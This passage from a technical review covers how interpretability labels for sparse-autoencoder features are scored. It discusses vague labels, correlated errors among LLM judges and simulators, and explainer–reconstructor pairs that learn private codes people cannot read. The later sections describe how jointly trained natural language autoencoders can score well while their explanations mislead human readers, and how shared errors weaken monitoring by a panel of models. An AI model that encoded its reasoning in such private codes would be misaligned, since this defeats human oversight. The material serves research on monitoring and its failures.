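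Now suppose the researchers take all their inactive passages from other scientific text, about enzymes or gravity. The simulator predicts that these are active too, so it gets every active passage right and every inactive one wrong. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, although only the inactive passages have changed.

Two measures describe how well a label fits a feature. One is precision, which has its usual statistical meaning here, not the one from the tests of self-explanations.

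recall = active passages that fit the label ÷ all active passages

precision = active passages that fit the label ÷ all passages that fit the label

The label "Scientific terms" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. The table compares it with an exact label and with a narrow one, which fits 60 of the active passages and no inactive ones.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy, random text | Balanced accuracy, other scientific text |
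|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of chemical elements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientific terms | 100% | 5% | 99% | 50% |
| Names of metallic elements | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

When the comparison passages are random text, the narrow label loses 20 points because it misses 40% of the cases. The broad label loses one point, even though it fits 20 times as many passages as it should.

More generally, let *a* be the share of passages that activate the feature and *b* the share that fit the label. If the label fits every active passage, then:

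precision = *a* ÷ *b*

balanced accuracy against random text = 1 − (*b* − *a*) ÷ 2(1 − *a*)

The balanced accuracy is never below 1 − *b*/2, however rare the feature is. If the feature responded only to a single element, found in 0.001% of passages, the precision of the label "scientific terms" would fall to 0.05%, but its balanced accuracy would still be 99%. The score mostly reflects how rare scientific terms are, rather than how closely the label matches the feature.

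A real test could easily miss the one-point difference between the exact label and the broad one. With 100 random inactive passages, about one test in seven would include no scientific text, so both labels would get a perfect score.

A broad label loses many points only if it fits a large share of ordinary text. For example, a label about linking verbs in Paulo and colleagues' study scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It was fairly specific about the words but vague about the context. In detection, the simulator wrongly accepted a passage with the phrase "is better in the long run" and one where a neuroscientist "calls the research" a tour de force. In fuzzing, few of the randomly marked words in the inactive passages were linking verbs, so the simulator could still reject those passages.

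### Metrics that favour the wrong breadth

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for scoring labels. They start with an imaginary neuron that activates on pictures of pets. On pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the label "animal" has perfect recall and the label "dog" has perfect precision. Neither measure alone identifies "pet" as the best label, but intersection over union (IoU) does. It divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one.

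Their two sanity checks make a correct label worse. In the missing-labels check, they remove the label from a random half of the inputs it fits. In the extra-labels check, they add it to other inputs at random until twice as many inputs have it. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The researchers used both real neurons and simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

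| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both checks | Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall), area under the precision–recall curve |
| Fail extra labels, so favour broad labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on a mix of highly active and random inputs |
| Fail missing labels, so favour narrow labels | Precision, difference in average activation, versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that predict the concept from the activation |
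| Fail both checks | Accuracy, rank correlation |

Detection and fuzzing scores are usually balanced accuracies, and OpenAI's simulation score is a correlation on a mix of highly active and random text. Doubling the number of inputs that fit the label noticeably lowered balanced accuracy for only 54% of real neurons. The same change lowered correlation for 99.9% of them on an ordinary sample, but for only 60% when half the inputs were highly active. For the invented feature, using a sample where half the passages are active raises the correlation between containing a scientific term and activating the feature to 0.98, from 0.22 over all 100,000 passages.

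Most of these failures occur because the neuron is rarely active. When a simulated neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels check. Sparse autoencoder features are usually active much less often than that.

The checks add and remove labels at random, whereas a real broad label makes most of its errors on related text. But Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results with real broader categories. They also caution that passing the checks isn't enough to make a metric good.

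Researchers use the failing metrics partly because the better ones require more passages. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain about one that activates the element feature. Researchers can include extra active passages and correct for the oversampling, but the result will be noisy. With 100 active and 100 random inactive passages, the estimated precision of "scientific terms" would be 100% if none of the inactive passages were scientific, 9% if one was, and 3% if three were.

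### Narrow labels and features with several meanings

A label can also be too narrow rather than too vague, covering only part of what activates its feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that 92% of labels at least partly described their features' strongest examples, but some features were also active on sentences that did not contain the labelled concept. An ordinary detection test can expose this fault if its active passages are varied enough.

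Sometimes a feature is hard to label because it has more than one meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a feature that activates on about 0.01% of tokens and responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. The label "Socrates" misses the second meaning. A label like "well-known names" covers both, but it also fits many names that don't activate the feature. Rewording a single broad description won't solve this, because the two meanings have so little in common.

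A random sample of text will probably mention neither Socrates nor Los Angeles, so a simulator could get a perfect score with almost any label by always predicting no activity. Tests that deliberately include active passages, as Paulo and colleagues' did, avoid this problem, but they can still miss a second meaning if none of the chosen passages contain it.

The paper therefore proposes a test in which the simulator reads a label and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. The passages are drawn one each from the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the feature's activations. The score is the share of rankings that are exactly right, and random guessing would average one in six.

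The researchers applied this test to more than 600 autoencoders and compared features by dominance, their average share of the total activation. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. They conclude that some autoencoders have hidden polysemanticity, in which each feature appears to have one meaning but the most heavily used features mix several.

The gap is small, and about a third of the autoencoders did not show it. A low score could also mean that the label was vague, or that the feature had one meaning but how strongly it activated was hard to predict. Better evidence comes from 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with known concepts, so the researchers didn't need a language model to judge the features. The dominant features in these autoencoders were also less likely to be active for only one concept.

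Whether a feature has one meaning or several also depends on how finely people divide concepts, as the paper acknowledges. Most readers would call "chemical elements" one concept, but someone could divide it into metals, gases and a few other groups.

For a feature with clearly separate meanings, a list of them may be more useful than a broad label. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights* that explainers given only highlighted activations often produce labels like "variety of words on variety of topics". Their method instead groups the passages that activate a feature by which earlier parts of the model contributed to the activation. The explainer describes each group separately, then combines the descriptions. This takes more work and requires transcoders, networks that approximate some of the target model's layers with sparse features.

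Researchers disagree about whether such a list is a success. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) accepts a label that names several unrelated concepts if it covers everything the feature encodes. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judge to give an unrelated list a score of 1 and a "useful but moderately broad" label a score of 3. The difference makes sense because *SAEVerbalizer* selects features with a single meaning, while *FADE* evaluates how well a label fits whatever the feature does.

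### Harder negative examples

The most direct way to expose a vague label is to include inactive passages that are close to the labelled concept. Paulo and colleagues suggested finding them through similar features, which have similar decoder directions (what they contribute when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 random inactive passages for each feature and up to 50 in which a similar feature is active, and reports a separate score for each kind. A combined score would depend on the mix. For example, the label "scientific terms" would score about 75% if half the inactive passages were random and half were scientific.

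*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes testing whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. McCann examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82% shared a label with at least one other. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". According to their notes, some of these were active mainly in algebra or scientific writing, which the label leaves out. The collection includes many features for singular and plural words, so its labels probably repeat more than those of a random sample would.

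In McCann's test, the simulator reads a feature's label and two passages, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature. The simulator estimates how likely each passage is to activate the labelled feature. If the label fits both passages equally well, the simulator ranks them correctly only about half the time.

McCann estimates that comparing a feature with eight neighbours, using four pairs of passages for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as calculating a detection score. This estimate seems to count a detection score as a single query. But Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages in groups of five, which takes 40 queries, while McCann's test takes 64. The real difference could therefore be fairly small, apart from the work of finding the neighbours.

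Hard negatives can also give a reasonable label a low score when an autoencoder has divided a concept oddly. In *DECODE* (2026), a participant found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a common cause. Training encourages the autoencoder to use few features at once, so a feature for mathematics may become inactive whenever a more specific algebra feature is active. The most accurate label would then be "mathematics except algebra". A low score for "mathematics" would be correct, but it would result from a flaw in the autoencoder.

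### Generating examples from the label

Researchers can also have a language model write new passages from a label, then check whether those passages activate the feature. A model given the label "scientific terms" would probably write about photosynthesis and gravity as well as oxygen. If its passages resembled the scientific ones in the collection, only about 5% would activate the element feature.

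*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a real example of a feature whose existing label described instructions for web development. Passages written from that label did not activate the feature at all. A new label specified the programming language Dart and some of its components, and passages written from it activated the feature strongly.

Generated text can also show that a label omits a condition when the original collection cannot. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", the label "Tom" will score perfectly, even against hard negatives from that collection. A new sentence with "Tom" but no "Hello" before it could expose the mistake. When the researchers measured precision and recall on features with known text patterns, about half had nearly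 perfect labels, and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees.

But this method favours narrow labels. Passages written from "names of metallic elements" would all activate the element feature, so the label would look perfect despite missing the other elements. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated examples with a measure of recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did for OpenAI's labels. The result also depends on the model that writes the passages. If that model mentioned an element in every passage about science, the label "scientific terms" would look precise.

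### A structured language for labels

Another approach is to restrict how the explainer can write labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language with three basic units. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, and a *field* matches a category of related words. The explainer can put units in sequence, offer alternatives, make a unit optional or limit a label to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` means a time followed by "p.m."

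These labels scored about as well overall as ordinary ones and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. They were also more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's active passages, it produced identical labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the standard methods. Consistency helps researchers notice when two features do the same thing.

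The researchers also asked 24 AI experts to read labels for 12 features. For each feature, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that should not. On 9 of the 12 features, they separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with structured labels as with ordinary ones. One participant read an ordinary label about hours in the "p.m." format as meaning any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", while everyone who read the structured version included it. The researchers had chosen features with accurate labels of both kinds, so the study measured how well people understood accurate labels, not how often the explainer writes them.

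A structured label can still be vague, since `[:field scientific term:]` is valid. It can also be too terse, as with `[:field musician:]`, which suggests the word "guitarist" but described a feature that responded to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Language models sometimes make mistakes in the new notation, and for features with many meanings they produce long, incoherent lists.

### Separate scores for separate faults

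Puri and colleagues use four scores because one number can't show what is wrong with a label:

- *Clarity* is how much more strongly the feature responds to passages written from the label than to random text.
- *Responsiveness* is how well the feature's activation separates natural passages that express the labelled concept from those that don't.
- *Purity*, which van der Ben and colleagues also measured, is whether strong activations fall on the labelled concept.
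- *Faithfulness* is how much changing the feature's activation can make the model write about the concept. This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness.

One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Belts are rare in random text, so this broad label did well on natural passages and had high responsiveness and purity. Its clarity was low because new passages about belts seldom activated the feature. This is a real example of the same problem as "scientific terms". Another feature's label described its main meaning, and low purity showed that the feature had other meanings too.

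The scores don't always show clearly what is wrong with a label. A third label was too broad but had low responsiveness and purity, perhaps because its concept also appeared in many inactive passages. Low clarity can also mean that a label is wrong. The method requires a capable language model to write and rate the passages, and Puri and colleagues advise against using models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

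Their results suggest that vague labels may become more common as autoencoders grow. Average clarity fell from 0.57 in an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to 0.46 in one with about 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suspect that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for an explainer to describe each feature exactly.

Puri and colleagues also write that simulation scoring tends to favour broad labels, but their evidence is mixed. Among labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had slightly better clarity than average but worse purity. Low purity means the neurons also responded strongly to things their labels didn't cover, so these labels were, if anything, too narrow.

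### When a broad label is right

Some features are broad, and a more specific label would be wrong. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were better at excluding passages where the feature was inactive, but missed more of the passages where it was weakly active. The broader label was clearly better for the feature active on "buffer", "buff" and *Buffy*.

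How broad a label should be can depend on which activations count. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is strongly active on the Golden Gate Bridge and seems to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" covers the strong activations, and "San Francisco landmarks" also covers weaker ones. The researchers doubt that very weak activations mean much, which favours the narrower label.

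A broad label can also be useful. The chance that the element feature is active rises from 0.1% to 5% when a passage is known to contain a scientific term. The label "scientific term" is enough for someone who wants to set aside features unrelated to poetry, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model has detected a mention of lead.

Researchers can test whether a label is too broad by comparing it with a narrower one on the same passages, including hard negatives. If the narrower label fits as many active passages and fewer inactive ones, as "names of chemical elements" does, the original was vague. If the narrower label misses many active passages, the feature may be broad or have several meanings, and researchers need to look at what the missed passages have in common.

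## Misreadings and private codes shared by explainer and simulator

A label can seem precise and score well on difficult passages yet still mislead people, because the score depends on what the simulator takes the label's words to mean. If the explainer misuses a term and the simulator misreads it in the same way, the predictions are right and the score stays high, but a person who reads the term in its ordinary sense gets a false idea of the feature.

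Suppose a feature is active on exaggerated praise, whether sincere or not. The explainer labels it "sarcasm", and the simulator also applies that word to any exaggerated praise. A detection test has 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it is inactive. Of the active passages, 30 are sarcastic in the ordinary sense and 70 are sincere. Ten of the inactive passages are sarcastic remarks without any praise, such as "Do you need a map to find the sink?"

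| Reader of the label "sarcasm" | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that shares the explainer's usage | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Person who uses the ordinary meaning | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 60% |

Someone who used this feature to find sarcasm would get 30 of the 40 sarcastic passages, but also 70 sincere ones.

The usual controls would not reveal the problem. The simulator does badly with a shuffled label, so the original label looks informative. Hard negatives don't help either, because the simulator correctly predicts no activation on sarcastic remarks that contain no praise. And if a model with the same habit writes new passages from the label, it will produce exaggerated praise, which activates the feature.

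Such misreadings are probably uncommon for everyday words, since language models learn those words from human writing. They are more likely for subjective terms. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) presents a method for finding these misreadings. It measures how adding a phrase such as "enthusiastic" to the prompt changes a model's output, compares the effects of different phrases, and looks for pairs whose similarity or difference conflicts with what people expect.

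### The case for a separate simulator

OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator in 2023. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) argued that the two should be different models. Otherwise, the explainer could use "an uninterpretable code, or a misunderstood concept" and still get a high score. They also wanted the simulator to be "human aligned", meaning it predicts activations much as a person would.

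They studied neurons in image classifiers and described each one with a weighted list of concepts. One explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". Their simulator, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, estimates the probability that each concept is in the picture. If the probabilities are 90% for skis, 10% for a snowmobile and 0% for a sled, these three terms predict an activation of 2.60 × 0.9 + 2.78 × 0.1 = 2.62. As in OpenAI's test, the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

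To align the simulator with people, Oikarinen and Weng fitted its probabilities to human labels for a large set of photographs. But they adjusted only two numbers, which set the simulator's confidence. The adjustment can't change which pictures the simulator ranks as the best match for a word, so it can't correct a misunderstood concept.

The explainer behind their best method was also closely related to the simulator, as both belonged to a family of models called SigLIP. They therefore repeated the test with a simulator from an older family, CLIP. These are the average scores for one classifier:

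| Source of the explanations | SigLIP simulator | CLIP simulator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 | −22% |
| Human-made image labels | 0.292 | 0.255 | −13% |
| An earlier method that uses CLIP | 0.187 | 0.173 | −8% |

Every score fell with CLIP as the simulator, probably because it is a weaker one. But SigLIP's explanations lost the most and CLIP's the least, as one would expect if a simulator predicts unusually well from a related model's explanations. Two other methods lost 14% and 19%, so SigLIP's extra loss was modest for this classifier. The difference was clearer for a second classifier, where SigLIP's explanations lost 28% and the other methods' lost 12% to 20%. SigLIP's explanations still scored highest with either simulator.

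Some of the advantage of related models may come from word choice rather than misreadings. The human-made labels include words like "leporid" (a rabbit or hare), which a simulator may not recognise. An explainer that resembles the simulator is more likely to choose words the simulator knows.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check only if it doesn't misread the same terms as the first. The closest evidence comes from studies of how often models give the same wrong answers.

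*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points to the agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies.

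More accurate models agreed more in their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

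If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and their errors are independent, they would agree about 65.3% of the time. Both would be right 64% of the time, and both would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

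Both papers found that this affects models that grade other models. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Judges also favoured models from other families that tended to make the same mistakes as they did. A simulator could favour explanations from similar models for the same reason.

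In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps to pair models from different families. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

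shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of the false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the measured average within model families for one way of reading the models' judgments, they would both accept 9.8% of the claims. At 0.26, the average across families, the overlap would fall to 8.2%. If the models came from the same family but each accepted only 15% of the false claims, it would fall to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than one from a different family.

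The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims when the researchers used one simple classifier to read the judgments from the models' activations, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when they used another.

How similar models' errors are also depends heavily on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models on rough estimates of quantities, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini, the two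 best models in the study, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Good models therefore don't always make the same mistakes.

### What a panel of simulators adds

Using several simulators is a natural response, but correlated errors limit its value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

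votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

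If the errors of Mayne and colleagues' five simulators were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the five would provide about as much evidence as two independent simulators. The same caution applies to the three simulators in Poché and colleagues' replication that agreed on about 85% of their predictions.

None of these studies measured misreadings of words in explanations, so their figures don't show how common shared misreadings are. Models usually agree about a word because they have all learned its ordinary meaning. A panel can reveal that one simulator reads a term oddly, but when all the simulators read it the same way, their agreement doesn't show whether the reading is correct.

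### Training the explainer and simulator together

An existing model chosen as the simulator can share the explainer's misreadings only if the two already have similar habits. Training them together can create new shared habits. This is a concern for natural-language autoencoders, whose descriptions of activations did not help Karvonen and colleagues' simulators.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, describe how they work. Both parts start as copies of the target model:

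1. The verbaliser receives one activation from the target, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training makes the reconstructor more accurate, and rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close reconstruction.

The reconstructor is in effect a simulator that predicts an activation from an explanation. Its score is the fraction of variance explained:

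score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

The score doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the verbaliser began producing garbled text while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts, and they penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and the joint training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

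Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings. If the verbaliser swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction would stay the same, but a person reading the text would take cats for dogs and dogs for cats. The proof covers any reversible change of wording, but it doesn't show how often training produces one.

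### Does the text keep its ordinary meaning?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor depended on odd details of wording, a rewrite with the same meaning should lower the score sharply. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French, but each change caused only a small drop, and the drops did not grow during training. Condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but condensing also removes information.

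Edits to the meaning of an explanation give more direct evidence. One explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of a line of verse about a carrot suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the next rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in Claude's activations. When applied strongly enough, the change made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes, although it worked only about half the time. At least in this case, the reconstructor's handling of the words roughly matched their ordinary meaning.

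The explanations were still often false. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were true, compared with 28% of those about particular names and 24% of those about other details. Removing true claims lowered the reconstruction score more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows that the score may depend little on whether the explanations are true. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from statements Claude had deliberately made false. After the joint training, their scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's statements were implausible, meaning not true of the text. The first autoencoder was a weak baseline, because only 7.6% of its statements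 were plausible, down from 21% before the joint training.

The training did remove some useless text. The researchers added to every starting summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement can survive if it varies consistently with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn what it indicates.

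But the result doesn't prove that the second autoencoder used a private code. Even Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction. An autoencoder that started with only the last paragraph of each summary, the part about the final word, scored 0.67. The target was also a fairly small model, and the researchers used less training data than Anthropic had for the same model.

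### Testing with an independent reconstructor

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for private codes using simple stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so a program could check every claim. To test whether a claim mattered to the reconstructor, Dingeto replaced it with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse.

Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In an invented example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever the object in a story is a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to treat "mirror" as a sign of a lamp. In the parts of the text where codes appeared, the original reconstructor relied on 53% to 89% of the claims, while a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser relied on only 8% to 23%. The second reconstructor still relied on the true claims, so it was not simply worse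 at reading the text. The codes developed even though the verbalisers had first trained on correct descriptions.

The result is clear for these small artificial worlds, but less so for autoencoders that describe ordinary text. Dingeto also tested a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when the content words were hidden, so the score depended on the general subject of the text rather than its exact wording. Only about 2% of the specific claims measurably affected the reconstruction. This is probably an underestimate, because the test misses some claims that matter, but it suggests that the autoencoder could score well without getting the details right.

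Denamganaï tried the same kind of exchange with released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each reconstructor compared the other autoencoder's explanations with one true description of a conversation and eight false ones that differed from it in only one or two claims. Qwen's reconstructor did no better than Gemma's with Qwen's explanations, so there was no sign of a private code there. Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's with Gemma's explanations, at least before Denamganaï paraphrased the true descriptions.

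For both autoencoders, however, inaccurate or incomplete explanations were a bigger problem than private codes. The explanations were good enough to show which conversation they came from, but usually not good enough to separate a true description from a similar false one. A language model that read them achieved only 12% of the possible improvement over unrelated explanations for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves.

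### Which safeguards catch what

When an explainer has been trained with its simulator, researchers should test it with a different simulator that took no part in the training. Dingeto's experiments strongly support this. Researchers should also check that the new simulator makes good use of explanations known to be true, because a lower score may only mean that the new simulator is worse at using explanations. The same test is useful when the original simulator stays fixed during training, since the explainer can still learn to exploit its misreadings.

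Choosing the independent simulator from another model family is sensible but gives only limited protection, because models from different developers share many errors, and a misreading that is common in their training data could affect them all. The results are more informative if researchers also test explanations from several unrelated sources, as Oikarinen and Weng did, to see whether one explainer's scores drop much more than the others' when the simulator changes.

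Paraphrasing labels before simulation is an easy way to detect codes that depend on exact wording. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels and found that simulation scores barely changed, which suggests that such codes are uncommon in labels from explainers without special training. But a simulator that misunderstands a concept will often misunderstand the paraphrase too. For example, a simulator that applies "sarcasm" to sincere praise will probably do the same with "sarcastic remarks".

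Human spot checks are the only one of these safeguards that directly compares the simulator's reading with a person's. The person should predict the same cases as the simulator, using the same explanations. In the sarcasm example, with ten active and ten inactive passages, the person would get about 12 right and the simulator about 19. If 5% of labels had this kind of problem, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A second person should read the same labels, because people also disagree about what explanations imply.

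In a narrower human check by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two of the researchers read 186 explanations and decided whether each one indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested. Their judgments matched those of the model grading the explanations 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader interpreted the text as people would, but it doesn't show that the text correctly described Claude's activations.

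## Whether successful prediction shows that an explanation is faithful

Even if a simulator reads an explanation as a person would and correctly predicts the target's behaviour, the explanation could still be wrong about why the target behaves that way. How much this matters depends on what "faithful" means, and researchers use the word in different ways.

### The argument from prediction

Mayne and colleagues infer faithfulness from a good prediction score. This inference assumes that faithful explanations help prediction and that unfaithful ones rarely do. The second assumption is plausible if the related inputs vary enough, because a false account of the model would have to match its behaviour on many different inputs by luck.

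Researchers already judge some explanations by how well they predict a model's outputs. LIME's linear model counts as a good explanation if it reproduces the target model's outputs near a given input, even though nobody believes the target itself is linear. Mayne and colleagues treat a written rationale similarly, as a simple model expressed in words.

In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning from whether it helped cause the answer. For example, a judge who decides in court and writes out her reasons that evening can still report them accurately. The team argues that researchers should care about faithfulness "regardless of causality", because more capable models will do more of their reasoning before they write anything.

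A rationale written after the answer can be faithful, but it still has to describe whatever produced the answer. Karvonen and colleagues set a weaker requirement in their work on CHIVE, where an explanation is a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation. A correct prediction is direct evidence for a claim about behaviour, but weaker evidence for a claim about what happens inside the model, because different processes can produce the same outputs.

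### A loan model that uses postcodes

A loan model might approve applicants from certain postcodes and refuse everyone else, while its stated rationale is that it approves people with high incomes. Most people in the approved postcodes have high incomes, so a simulator that relies on the rationale will usually predict the model's decisions correctly, even though the rationale is unfaithful.

| Type of applicant | Ordinary applications | Applications chosen to separate income from postcode |
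|---|---|---|
| High income, approved postcode | 475 | 250 |
| Low income, other postcode | 475 | 250 |
| High income, other postcode | 25 | 250 |
| Low income, approved postcode | 25 | 250 |
| Correct predictions from "income" | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Correct predictions from "postcode" | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

If the simulator was right half the time without the rationale, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) on ordinary applications is 90%, far higher than any model's overall score in Mayne and colleagues' study, even though the rationale is false. On the second set, the gain is zero. A small test might miss the problem. With 20 ordinary applications, a simulator using the false rationale would predict every decision correctly about 36% of the time.

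Mayne and colleagues pair real records that differ in at most two features, which gives some protection against false rationales. Two applicants who differ only in income would get the same decision, which would expose a rationale that falsely cites income. But when two features usually go together, a real dataset has few pairs that differ in only one of them. If a pair differs in both income and postcode, the false rationale will usually predict the decision correctly.

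A simulator can identify the right criterion without identifying how the model applies it. One version of the loan model might look up each postcode in a stored list, while another might calculate how often people in each area have repaid their loans. "It decides by postcode" is true of both, and they could make the same decision on every application received so far. They might differ on applications from a newly built suburb, but if they agreed on every possible application, no test of their decisions could tell them apart.

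Jacovi and Goldberg observed that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. In the July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models. They cite evidence that models with similar accuracy can have substantially different explanations, and note that one model may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

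### Labels that don't identify causes

OpenAI had warned that its neuron labels describe when a neuron is active, not what its activity does. Huang and colleagues tested whether the labels could still be used to predict the neurons' effects.

Their method copies a neuron's activation from one prompt to another. The researchers give GPT-2 the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the activation of a neuron whose label is about years. They then give GPT-2 the same prompt with 2023 instead of 2000 and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If this neuron carries the year that GPT-2 uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

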